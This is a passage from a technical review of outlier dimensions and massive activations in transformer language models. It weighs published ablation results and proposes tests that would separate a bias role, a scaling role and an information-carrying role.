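The comparison is uneven, partly because the five largest channels in Llama-3.1-8B are similar in size and a different one is largest in almost every layer, so removing one leaves the other four. Conzelmann and colleagues also ranked channels by their averages over tokens at the inputs to attention. A spike on one token in 2,048 would add only about 0.03 to that average before the learned gain is applied, even at the normalized maximum of 64. Channel 291 may therefore have nothing to do with massive activations, and the small effect of removing it doesn't conflict with what happened when Sun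 and colleagues zeroed massive activations in LLaMA2.

Models other than diffusion models can also depend this heavily on one channel. The 1.3-billion-parameter transformer described earlier broke down without its dominant channel, but it worked almost normally when the channel's average value replaced it.

Conzelmann and colleagues call channel 3848 an "indispensable carrier of information" and also compare it to a constant bias. These are different roles, but removing the channel would cause a collapse in either case. Replacing the channel's value with its average would distinguish them, but they report no such test. The channel's steadiness across tokens makes a bias or a scaling factor more likely. The model's tolerance of compression is another hint, since it lost only 1.8% on GSM8K with 3-bit weights, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 64.7%.

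It is also unclear whether diffusion training causes the channel. Conzelmann and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a second model that differed only in its training objective, each with 160 million parameters, and neither developed such a channel. DREAM-7B, a diffusion model fine-tuned from Qwen-2.5-7B, closely resembles Qwen rather than LLaDA.

### One function or several

Rescaling is the best candidate for a function that outlier dimensions share across several definitions. Almost every transformer uses normalization, so a large enough value shrinks the rest of its vector, whether it appears at one token or at all of them. Dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B shows both patterns, since it is above 1,000 at the first token and also large at most others. Rescaling also explains why setting a dimension to zero can do so much damage while setting it to its average does none.

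However, massive activations and residual sinks can occur separately. Qiu and colleagues found no massive activations in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned attention sinks that don't belong to any token of the text, but it still has residual sinks. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has a largest activation of only 38.5 but a persistent outlier in dimension 1572. Both patterns may involve rescaling, but massive activations apparently serve a function in attention that a model can perform by other means, while residual sinks act on the normalization of the residual stream.

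Differences in the learned gains are a more serious problem for a single explanation. In the models of Qiu and colleagues, the outlier shrinks the other dimensions during normalization, and tiny gains then suppress the outlier itself. But Dettmers and colleagues found values around −40 in inputs, most of which had already been normalized, and Raman and colleagues found gains that created outliers. In those models, the dimension itself makes a large contribution to the next layer. If Dettmers and colleagues zeroed the same inputs they measured, normalization had already rescaled the other dimensions, so losing the rescaling can't fully explain the rise in perplexity.

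Three changes to a single dimension in a pre-LN model would show whether the dimension acts only as a fixed bias, as a steady scaling factor, or as a carrier of information. The table shows how much damage each change should cause in each case.

| Change | Fixed bias | Scaling factor | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with its average at the same position | Little | Little | Large |
| Set it to zero after normalization | Large | Little | Large |
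| Keep its normalized value, but leave it out when scaling the other dimensions | Little | Large | Little |

A scaling factor that varies with the input would also suffer from the first change, because its variation would then carry information.

The published results support more than one answer. Massive activations in LLaMA2 pass the first test, so they carry little input-specific information, but they could be either a bias or a scaling factor. The 1.3-billion-parameter transformer still worked when its outliers at the input to attention were set to their average, but not when they were set to zero, which fits a bias if the zeroing came after normalization. Macocco and colleagues zeroed the last layer's outliers in opt-13b and gemma-9b and saw almost no effect, which fits either a scaling factor or a dimension with no function there. The outliers they found in pythia-12b directly raise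 the scores of common words, so they act mainly as a bias. GPT-2's most variable dimension after fine-tuning contains the answer to a classification task, which neither a fixed bias nor a steady scaling factor could do. None of these studies tried the third change.
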